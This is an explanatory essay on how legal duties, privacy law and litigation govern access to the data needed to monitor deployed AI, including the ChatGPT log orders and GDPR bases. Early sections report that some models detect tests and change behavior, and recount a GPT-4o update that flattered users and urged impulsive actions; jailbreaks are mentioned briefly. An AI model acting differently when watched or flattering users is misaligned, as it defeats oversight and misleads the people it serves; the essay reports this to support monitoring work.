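# How legal duties open access to the data needed to monitor deployed AI

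## What monitoring deployed AI requires and who holds the data

Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how people use an AI system after its release, how the system behaves and what harm it causes. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a single model may underlie many products. Private companies hold most of the evidence, including conversation logs, user counts and internal incident reports, and they publish some of it voluntarily. Some researchers doubt that voluntary disclosure will ever be enough and want legal duties, meaning requirements backed by sanctions, to collect, keep, report or hand over information. Whether such duties would open access to the data, and whether milder measures would work as well, depends a good deal on what the data are, who holds them and who is asking for them.

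### Why testing before release falls short

Before release, developers evaluate a model with sets of test questions, trials by experts and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output. These evaluations show what the model does under conditions that the tester chose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), publication AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two limits of such testing. A model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a clean result is only a sample of its behavior, and no laboratory can reproduce the variety of situations that real users create. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and change their behavior in response, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release for an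 international expert assessment.

Even a perfect test of a model wouldn't show how people will use it. Suppose recruiters use a language model to screen job applications. A tester can find out whether the model ranks applicants differently by name, but not how many employers will come to rely on it. The more employers use the model, the more places a rejected applicant will face any bias it has.

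An episode at OpenAI shows both problems. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on Friday, April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. After two days of watching early usage and user feedback, it changed its mind. It altered the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

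A better test might have caught this fault, and OpenAI said it would add one. OpenAI also admitted that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This problem is harder to fix in a laboratory, because only records of use could reveal the change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, concludes that governments need systems for reporting adverse events, since even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm.

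### Three kinds of information and their holders

Several parties stand between a model and the people it affects. The developer trains the model. The host runs it on servers and makes it available to customers. The application provider builds the product, and the user types into it. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds the affected people, who may never use the system themselves, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter enters into it.

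*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts what these parties know into three kinds of information. Later work, such as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), uses the same division.

*Model integration and usage information* covers who uses a model and where, such as the number of requests it serves in each industry. The host usually has this data because the requests pass through its servers. These totals are also needed to calculate incident rates, which divide the number of incidents by the amount of use.

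*Application usage information* describes what people do with a product, such as how many requests are for therapy or CV screening, or which outside tools the system operates. The application provider usually holds it. The host processes the same traffic, but its customers often expect it not to inspect that traffic beyond automated checks for safety or commercial purposes. Users have records of their own use and can donate them, as contributors did for WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

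*Impact and incident information* covers harm and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. This information is scattered among different holders. A company knows how many requests its model declined and how many accounts it closed for misuse, but it may not know that a recruiter in another country rejected someone because of a biased summary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Operators have good reason to watch these services closely, so their monitors probably catch less of the harm that spreads thinly through society.

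One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI is developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it holds nearly all the data except on what happens to people afterwards. When a learner uses Duolingo Max, which runs on GPT-4, both OpenAI and Duolingo receive the conversation. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it on Azure, and a third firm may build the product that people see. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the resulting mismatch, in which model providers may lack deployment data, while application developers have it but may be unable to share it. A legal duty that names only the developer would cover nearly all of the record for ChatGPT but miss much of it for Mistral Large on Azure.

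Open-weight models complicate the scheme further. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If an application provider rents cloud servers to run the model, the cloud host still processes the usage data. If a company or a private person runs it on their own machines, no central party has any records. A participant in a NIST workshop called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." A law could order every operator to keep logs, but the authorities would first have to know who the operators are. Without such logs, the remaining sources are surveys, reports from people who suffered harm, and traces in published output, none of which gives a full count of use.

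### How sensitive the data are

Requests for "the data" can mean very different things. The table runs from the least to the most revealing about individual people.

| Data | Example | What disclosure may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counts | Requests per industry or region | Little about any person; the company's markets |
| Incident summaries | Date, system involved, harm, likely cause | Sometimes the person involved; the company's failure |
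| Account identifiers | A name or e-mail address attached to flagged activity | Who used the system and, with the flag, what for |
| Full conversations | Everything the user typed and the model answered | Health, beliefs, work secrets, details about third parties |

A company can have a strong business reason to withhold data that identifies nobody. Stein and colleagues regard chat logs as the most privacy-sensitive item among their proposals, but they also warn that plain counts by sector or region may reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

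Removing names gives users limited protection because they put personal details into the text itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organizations had pseudonymized or aggregated. Incident summaries carry some of this risk too, because the times and details of an AI agent's actions could let an outsider work out who was using it. Companies can instead publish statistical summaries of conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, but its designers acknowledge that more privacy means less detail.

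An investigator's question determines how far down the table they have to go. Counts are enough to show that hospitals in one region all depend on a single model, but a person or program has to read the conversation to learn whether a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion.

### Three routes out of the company

Data can go from a company to a government, to a rival or to a researcher, and each recipient has different uses for it.

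Governments already collect company data outside AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymized payment data from card providers and publishes it for economic research. The Digital Economy Act 2017 also lets the office compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues see advantages in both approaches. They consider voluntary supply lighter and more flexible, but it depends on goodwill, and the companies that cooperate may not be typical. When the data consists of conversations, the government is also the recipient with the most power to do harm. Stein and Dunlop, who favor compulsory monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom.

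Competing developers need narrower data. If one developer finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, others may want to check whether their own models have the same weakness. They need to know the technique to do that, but not the name of the person who used it, let alone each other's customer figures.

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, describes a "use case information gap" in which policymakers lack evidence of how people use AI, so they can't tell which harms are common or investigate harms they have never heard of. Chat logs would help fill this gap. Researchers often want such revealing data, but it is also the data that companies and users have the most reason to withhold. Logs from consenting users are a skewed sample, since people who know that others will read their conversations may hold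 back or not take part.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The route alone doesn't determine the kind of exchange. A developer may brief an agency informally about a worrying capability or file a notice because the law requires one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

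*Information sharing* is the continuous exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments, largely on trust, before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* begins when an event meets a set definition. The company then notifies an authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it to. *Incident response* means containing the damage and recovering from it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update. A report may help others respond, but the Forum notes that receiving reports does not give an office the staff to act on them.

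The Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary sharing rather than mandatory reports, because very broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases and discourage candor. It adds that if taking part in a sharing group could itself trigger a duty to report, companies would tell the group less, so a badly drafted duty could reduce the sharing that already happens. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they are the companies that would bear the duties, but the mechanism is plausible. Others whom Sidhu and colleagues cite want mandatory reports of all incidents, including near misses, partly because harms that look trivial individually may be severe in total. Neither side has much experience with AI to draw on, because no system for collecting near misses has been widely adopted yet.

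### The present state of monitoring

NIST AI 800-4 is the most detailed recent survey of monitoring methods. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. It calls best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent."

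Some of the gaps Rao and colleagues found are technical. Logs are spread across distributed infrastructure, and operators often lack a reliable set of correct answers to check a live system against. Other gaps are organizational. Participants could not agree on who should monitor, and some did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues recorded what participants said but did not measure how common each problem is. They also covered only monitoring of the system itself, not the spread of AI through the economy, which accounts for much of Stein's first kind of information. Still, their findings suggest that a duty to hand over records will yield little unless somebody has first specified which records to keep.

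Companies also publish little of the data they already have. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers collect some information on use and impact but generally share neither summaries nor details, with Anthropic's usage reports as an early exception. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and usage and impact were among the most opaque topics. The researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the 2025 average is clearly low.

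Four barriers often come up in explanations of this reluctance to share information. Privacy law may forbid a company to pass on logs that contain personal data unless the user consents or an exception applies. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, even about safety. Fear of liability discourages a company from recording or sharing an account of harm that a regulator or plaintiff could later use against it. Trade secrecy gives it a reason to withhold details of its models, customers and markets that competitors would want.

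## Duties, permissions and promises: what each can change in law

Supporters of legal duties reason that a company can't promise its way past barriers such as privacy and competition law, while a legislature can change the law. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Monitoring needs data that companies hold.
2. Other laws forbid or penalize some sharing of that data.
3. A company's promise cannot displace those laws.
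4. A statute can.
5. Therefore binding duties open data that promises cannot.

The first four claims are largely true, with important exceptions. The conclusion doesn't quite follow from them, because a statute can remove a legal barrier without imposing a duty.

### Testing the premises

Some monitoring doesn't need company data. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and Stein and colleagues accept that a survey may be enough for a rough figure, such as how many people use a system. Researchers have also used outside estimates of web traffic. None of these sources gives access to a company's internal incident files, so the first premise, that monitoring needs company data, holds best for more detailed data.

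The second premise fits some of the four barriers better than others. Privacy and competition law can prohibit a disclosure, and companies unsure what competition law allows may also avoid lawful exchanges. Fear of liability only deters disclosure, since a company is usually allowed to describe its own failures. Trade secrecy is mostly a choice, because a company is free to disclose its own secrets. If it withholds usage counts for commercial reasons, removing legal barriers would not make it release them. A duty to disclose would still work here, but it would override the company's choice rather than another law, a function that the five-step argument leaves out.

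The third premise is true of a bare promise. If privacy law forbids a company to disclose a user's medical history, a pledge to share data with a safety institute doesn't make the disclosure lawful. A pledge between competitors may add a problem, since competition law examines agreements between rivals. But privacy laws often allow disclosure when the user consents, and a company can ask for consent. If the user agrees, the company has met a condition of the law and doesn't need to override it.

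Whether a statute can do better depends on who passes it. A US state can't override federal law, and neither Congress nor a state can suspend European data protection law for a company with users in Europe. Constitutional rights also limit legislatures. Even within one legal system, the new statute has to make clear that it overrides the older law, or the older law has to exempt legally required disclosures. Otherwise the company has to guess which obligation a court would put first.

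If all four premises hold, legislation can do what promises can't, but it need not impose a duty. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, let companies share information about cyber threats despite other laws, without requiring them to.

### Five legal positions

Suppose a company finds a conversation in which its chatbot gave a user dangerous medical advice. Under a *duty to report*, the company must notify an authority without being asked if the event meets the legal definition. If the authority has only a *power to demand* information, the company can wait to be asked, which may never happen if the authority hasn't heard of the problem.

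A *permission to share* lets the company pass on the conversation despite a law that would otherwise prevent it, but the company may still decide not to. A privacy exception, which allows a disclosure that privacy law would otherwise prohibit, can work as this kind of permission.

A *protection for those who share* reduces the legal risk of sharing. A liability shield might stop a plaintiff from using the company's report against it in court. An antitrust safe harbor is a rule or official assurance that specified kinds of cooperation between competitors won't count as a breach of competition law. Neither would make it lawful to reveal the user's medical details.

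A *promise*, or voluntary commitment, is something a company says it will do although no statute requires it. It can become enforceable if the company puts it in a contract, and consumer protection law may penalize the company if it misleads the public about its practices.

| Legal position | Must the company share? | Do other laws give way? | What its lawyer still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
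| Duty to report | Yes, when the defined event occurs or a deadline arrives | Only if the duty overrides them or they make an exception for it | Whether the event meets the definition |
| Power to demand | Yes, after a valid demand | Only on the same conditions | Whether the authority may ask for these records |
| Permission to share | No | Yes, for the data, purposes and recipients it covers | Whether the disclosure stays within those limits |
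| Protection for those who share | No | Only as far as it removes a particular penalty or claim | Which other penalties and claims remain |
| Promise | Only if a contract or another law makes it enforceable | No | Whether every applicable law already allows the disclosure |

One statute can combine several of these positions, for instance by requiring a report and limiting its use against the company that wrote it. A company's lawyer will focus on permissions and protections if the company is eager to share, and on the limits of the duty if it is reluctant.

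### What a promise can do

Companies can achieve much by contract when they want to share information and the law allows it. The Frontier Model Forum agreement of March 2025 covers information about exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorization, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. These limits partly address a company's worry that a rival will exploit its disclosures. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law, which it could not change. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements at member firms in the first year but doesn't describe them.

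Terms of service can also make later access to data easier. A company can tell users from the start that it may analyze conversations for safety research, or ask them to opt in to sharing. But a user who agrees to share a conversation about a friend's illness can't normally consent on the friend's behalf. Promises can also prevent access. If a company promises a customer that it will store no conversations, it will have none to provide when someone later requests them.

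The best-known promises in this field date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Other companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and publishing their models' capabilities and limitations, but not handing over records of use.

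In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this duty was no more durable than a promise. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement came twenty months after the White House commitments and was much narrower in scope than monitoring everyday use. The US and UK AI safety institutes also made voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release. Stein and colleagues suggested extending these agreements to data from after release.

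### Permission without a duty, and duties that open little

If the law is the only thing stopping a company from sharing information, a permission may be enough. For example, a developer that has discovered a jailbreak often wants others to know about it, and the warning is useful even if no other company contributes. But statistics suffer from selection bias when only some companies volunteer their figures, and a permission doesn't fix this because each company still chooses whether to take part and what to send.

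Duties can also produce misleading figures. Suppose the law requires developers to report serious incidents but not total use. One developer reports 40 incidents and another reports 10, so the first looks worse. But if the first handled 400 million conversations and the second 50 million, the second had twice as many incidents per conversation. The authority can't discover this unless it also knows each developer's total use.

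The wording of a duty matters just as much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, making their reports hard to compare, and that deadlines too short for a proper investigation produce unreliable reports. A power to demand information is more flexible because the authority can change its questions as it learns, but the authority has to know enough to ask for the right information. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments request a data point, analyze the result and use it to decide what to request next.

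A duty without matching exceptions can leave a company unable to obey one law without breaking another. For example, one country may order the company to hand over full conversations while another forbids it to disclose conversations involving that country's residents. The company might remove those residents from the data or ask a court to narrow the demand, but both would reduce what the authority receives.

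### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is harder to classify, because companies sign it voluntarily but can use it to help show compliance with the binding AI Act. One test is to ask what a company would still have to report if it withdrew its signature. That reporting is a duty. The rest is a promise, which the company can't cite as a legal obligation to justify disclosing personal data.

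This test is hard to apply where a statute is vague and a code fills in the details, such as how soon to send a report. A company that departs from the code may be breaking the law, or it may have found another lawful way to comply. Most companies would probably rather follow the code than have a court decide. Such a code can therefore open access to more data than an ordinary promise, but much of its force comes from the statute behind it.

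### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to build its models. Other news organizations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to learn how often it reproduced their work. To get them, they relied on the general rules of US litigation rather than any AI monitoring law. Those rules oblige each side to preserve relevant evidence and hand it over on request.

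On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected on grounds of cost and privacy, but Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 16 left the instruction in place despite any "contractual obligations" to users. Wang was concerned that the surviving logs might be a biased sample, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear of the lawsuit and delete the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this kind of reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

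OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it was legally required to keep them, as *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also had no effect on business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

OpenAI's general obligation to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) describes an agreement under which OpenAI would keep the older data unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The US court order had covered European users' chats for months, but the agreement did not require OpenAI to keep them.

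Preserving the logs did not give the plaintiffs access to them. The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In early November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Wang considered the others relevant too, because they could bear on OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use.

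Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found those interests adequately protected by the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting the use of the evidence. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) adds that he distinguished the logs from wiretapped calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Stein had to decide only whether Wang's orders were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so another judge could weigh the interests differently.

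OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, after its software had made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These came from two existing collections, of 78 million and 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows the litigation, quotes her instruction that the parties agree on a way to protect users' privacy.

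The parties still dispute whether OpenAI obeyed. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and concealed its ability to search them. They said the deletions had forced OpenAI to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

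The orders support the claim that compulsion can open data that a company would otherwise delete or withhold, but they opened it only to litigants for use in a copyright case. A researcher studying whether chatbots encourage delusions gained no access to the logs. The process was also slow. The plaintiffs asked for logs in May 2024 and waited about twenty months for a usable sample. By their count, the wider dispute over evidence took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. A regulator with clearer powers might move faster, but it would face the same difficulty if it didn't know which records the company had or could search.

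The case may also discourage companies from cooperating or keeping records. Wang had cited a lawsuit in which Anthropic produced an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, so one company's concession had become an argument for compelling another. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* suggested that OpenAI might have avoided the privacy problem by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. Some US states are moving in that direction with data minimization rules, which limit companies to the personal information they need. Under such rules, companies may have much less data to produce in response to a future order.

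## European data protection law: what changes when processing is legally required

In the EU, a company needs a legal reason before it keeps or shares users' conversations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires this reason, called a lawful basis, for all processing of personal data. Personal data means information about an identifiable person, and processing covers nearly anything a company might do with it, including storing it, analyzing it automatically and disclosing it. The rule binds the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. A US developer must also follow the rule if it offers its chatbot to people in the EU.

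The GDPR does not apply to anonymous totals, such as the number of requests per industry, so a company can publish them without a lawful basis, but it needs one to compute them from users' records. Full conversations are nearly always personal data, and incident reports sometimes are.

### Consent, legitimate interests and legal obligation

Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Suppose again that a chatbot has given a user dangerous medical advice, and the developer wants to keep the conversation, study it and send it to an authority. The most likely bases are consent, legitimate interests and legal obligation, which differ in who decides whether the processing happens.

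If the developer relies on consent, the user decides whether their data can be processed. The developer has to show that the user understood the request and freely agreed to the specific purpose. Silence doesn't count as consent, and the user can withdraw consent later.

A company that relies on legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f), first judges for itself whether it may process the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national privacy regulators, lists three conditions in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the company must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests or rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. A regulator or court may later weigh those interests differently.

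When processing is based on a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, a legislature has already decided that it should happen. The developer has to show that the law binds it and that it can't comply without this processing. It doesn't have to get the user's consent or weigh the user's interests against its own.

| | Consent | Legitimate interests | Legal obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
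| Who decides | The user | The company, subject to review | The EU or a member state |
| What the company must show | Free, specific and informed agreement | A legitimate interest, necessity and a favorable balance | A binding law that meets the GDPR's conditions, and necessity |
| Can the user stop it? | Yes, by withdrawing consent | The user can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds | No right to object |
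| Can the user have the data erased? | Yes, after withdrawal, if no other basis applies | Yes, after a successful objection | Not while the law requires the company to process the data |
| Can the user move the data to another service? | Yes, data that the user provided | No | No |

When users withdraw consent or object to processing, the records can become less complete, and those users may differ from the ones who do nothing. A legal obligation to process the data prevents this gap for the data it covers.

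A company doesn't always need a legal duty to process data lawfully, however. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, encourages companies to look for illegal content voluntarily. The EDPB considers that legitimate interests may support such investigations, a view that respondents to its consultation welcomed (EDPB, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith's *Bridging frameworks* describes them as typically resting on legitimate interests when they are voluntary and on legal obligation when the law requires them. A duty would therefore change the legal basis for this work, and with it the user's rights, but would not necessarily permit anything that was previously unlawful.

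### What counts as a legal obligation

Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, a legal obligation can justify processing only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state and applies to the controller. The law must determine the purpose of the processing, serve an objective of public interest and be proportionate to its aim. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR, add that the law should be clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects, and that one law can cover several processing operations.

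A legal obligation can fail these conditions. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission to publish the declarations online. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the aim of preventing corruption, but ruled out publishing the names of the declarants' partners and relatives online because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. A law that ordered developers to publish full conversations about AI incidents would probably face the same objection.

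It also matters which company the law binds. If a bank uses a developer's model to answer customers, the bank is usually the controller and the developer is a processor, which handles the data on the bank's instructions. A reporting duty on the developer doesn't place a legal obligation on the bank. The duty may still help the developer, because the GDPR lets a processor depart from the controller's instructions when EU or member state law requires it to.

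Laws from outside the EU don't create a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c). If California or New York orders a developer to report an incident, the order binds the developer there but doesn't meet this condition. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, took this position in a 2014 opinion on the directive that the GDPR replaced, citing a US whistleblowing law as an example. It added that complying with foreign law might be a legitimate interest, subject to the usual balancing. The New York court's order to preserve ChatGPT logs raised this problem for European users' chats.

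The developer's easiest solution is to leave personal data out of the American report. If the report needs details about a European user, the developer needs another lawful basis, most likely legitimate interests, and must also follow the GDPR's separate rules on sending data outside the EU. A company may thus have a state-law duty to report while the user has a right under European law to object to the processing.

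### *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*

The Court of Justice considered the boundary between legitimate interests and legal obligation in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, decided July 4, 2023). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had prohibited Facebook from combining its users' data with data about them from other services and websites without their consent. Meta challenged the decision, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice which lawful bases might justify the practice. One possible justification was answering lawful requests from authorities.

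The Court held that Meta could rely on a legal obligation only if the obligation met the conditions of Article 6(3) and the processing was actually necessary to comply with it and went no further than strictly necessary. The Court left the German judges to decide whether any law required Meta to collect and store data preventively so that it could answer any future requests. An authority's power to demand records therefore doesn't by itself entitle a company to keep everything in case the authority asks.

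The Court was stricter about companies volunteering data. It said that a private company such as Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting information to share with law enforcement, because this was unrelated to its commercial activity. Since a legal obligation could justify the same processing, the ruling strongly supports the claim that a legal duty can open access to data that a voluntary commitment cannot.

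AI safety work is hard to place on either side of that distinction. A developer that studies a harmful conversation to repair its chatbot is improving its own product. The Court accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights when the processing was as extensive as Meta's. The developer's case looks strongest for a limited investigation of its own failures, and much weaker for gathering conversations mainly because a public authority wants them.

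### Health data and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless a further exception applies, even when a valid legal obligation requires the processing. These categories include health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, all of which users discuss with general-purpose chatbots.

None of the Article 9 exceptions covers legal obligations in general. Companies may process sensitive data with the user's explicit consent or when they need it for legal claims. Other exceptions cover substantial public interest, public health and scientific research, but these depend on EU or member state law with suitable safeguards. A legislature that requires reports about harmful medical advice therefore also has to establish why the authority needs health data and how the law will protect the patient.

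The *Meta* judgment makes this problem hard to avoid in bulk collections such as a million chat logs, which will contain many sensitive items. The Court said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

The EDPB has considered whether to treat web scrapers more leniently, given their powers and capabilities and their efforts to keep sensitive data out. Europrivacy (2026) reports the board's view that there is no general exemption from Article 9 and that each case needs its own assessment. A chatbot company would probably find it harder than a scraper to qualify for leniency, because it runs the service and knows that people discuss their health on it.

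### Whether the AI Act creates a suitable obligation

The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and to report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also track and report serious incidents. Companies can be fined for breaching these duties, but lawyers can still disagree about whether the duties are precise enough to justify processing personal data.

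The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on September 17, 2026, support a broad reading of what counts as a legal obligation under the GDPR. Article 28(1) of the DSA requires platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures to keep minors safe, but it doesn't list any data that they should use. The EDPB still accepts that this duty can count as a legal obligation, as can the ban on profiling minors for advertising in Article 28(2). The company has to demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. By analogy, the AI Act's duty to collect "relevant" data on a system's performance might qualify too.

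A narrower reading relies on a recital in the AI Act, under which the Act provides a legal ground for processing personal data only where it specifically says so. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *EDPB Guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) similarly interpreted the draft DSA guidelines to mean that the DSA creates no new lawful basis and that legal obligation can cover processing "strictly necessary" to comply with express duties.

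The two readings can be partly reconciled. Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR supplies the lawful basis and the AI Act supplies the legal obligation it requires, so the recital need not prevent a company from relying on that article. The remaining dispute is over how much data a loosely worded duty makes necessary. The EDPB's treatment of minors suggests a cautious answer. The board accepts the general duty but says that platforms should avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and should not permanently store a user's age on the basis of Article 28 alone.

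Of the duties in the AI Act, incident reporting provides the strongest case for processing personal data. The company has to tell the authority what happened and what probably caused it, and it can't investigate without looking at the records of the event. Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR should cover that investigation and whatever the report needs to contain, which will seldom include the user's name.

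*Logs of high-risk systems* also have a fairly clear basis, because the AI Act requires companies to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. But the Act makes this period subject to other law, especially data protection law, so a company that relies on it to justify keeping logs still has to check the GDPR.

*General monitoring* is harder to justify as legally required. A duty to track serious incidents doesn't clearly require a developer to search every conversation for them, and the *Meta* judgment is a reason not to assume a duty to collect data preventively. The duty may not cover near misses either, since an event is a serious incident under the Act only if harm or a breach of fundamental rights has occurred. For both, a developer would be safer relying on legitimate interests and respecting users' objections.

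The narrow reading is more persuasive for sensitive data. The AI Act expressly allows some use of such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Reed Smith's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a proposal to extend this permission through a new Article 4a. The Act's incident provisions contain no comparable permission, which suggests its drafters did not mean them to authorize reports full of health data.

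*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter from a course for privacy professionals, describes compliance with the AI Act as often necessary for data protection "but rarely sufficient." The European Commission and the EDPB have been preparing more authoritative joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. *A view from Brussels* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of 2026. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects further changes to both laws and finds "tension and inconsistency" between them in places.

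### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA imposes a more precise duty on online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To get data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them.

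If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request for specified data, and the platform must comply. This legal obligation is much firmer than a general instruction to monitor, because a public authority has identified the purpose, the recipient and the data. The researcher still needs their own lawful basis, and processing sensitive data still requires an exception under Article 9.

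Article 40 of the DSA has limits. A platform can ask the Digital Services Coordinator to amend a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed procedure took effect only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the DSA. The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA have no chapter on Article 40, so they leave its application to personal data largely to the DSA's own safeguards.

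The AI Act gives outside researchers no right equivalent to the data access in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Article 40 covers a chatbot only to the extent that it is part of a designated platform or search engine. A researcher who wants to know how often chatbots encourage delusions may therefore have a legal way to get social network posts but not the chatbot conversations themselves.

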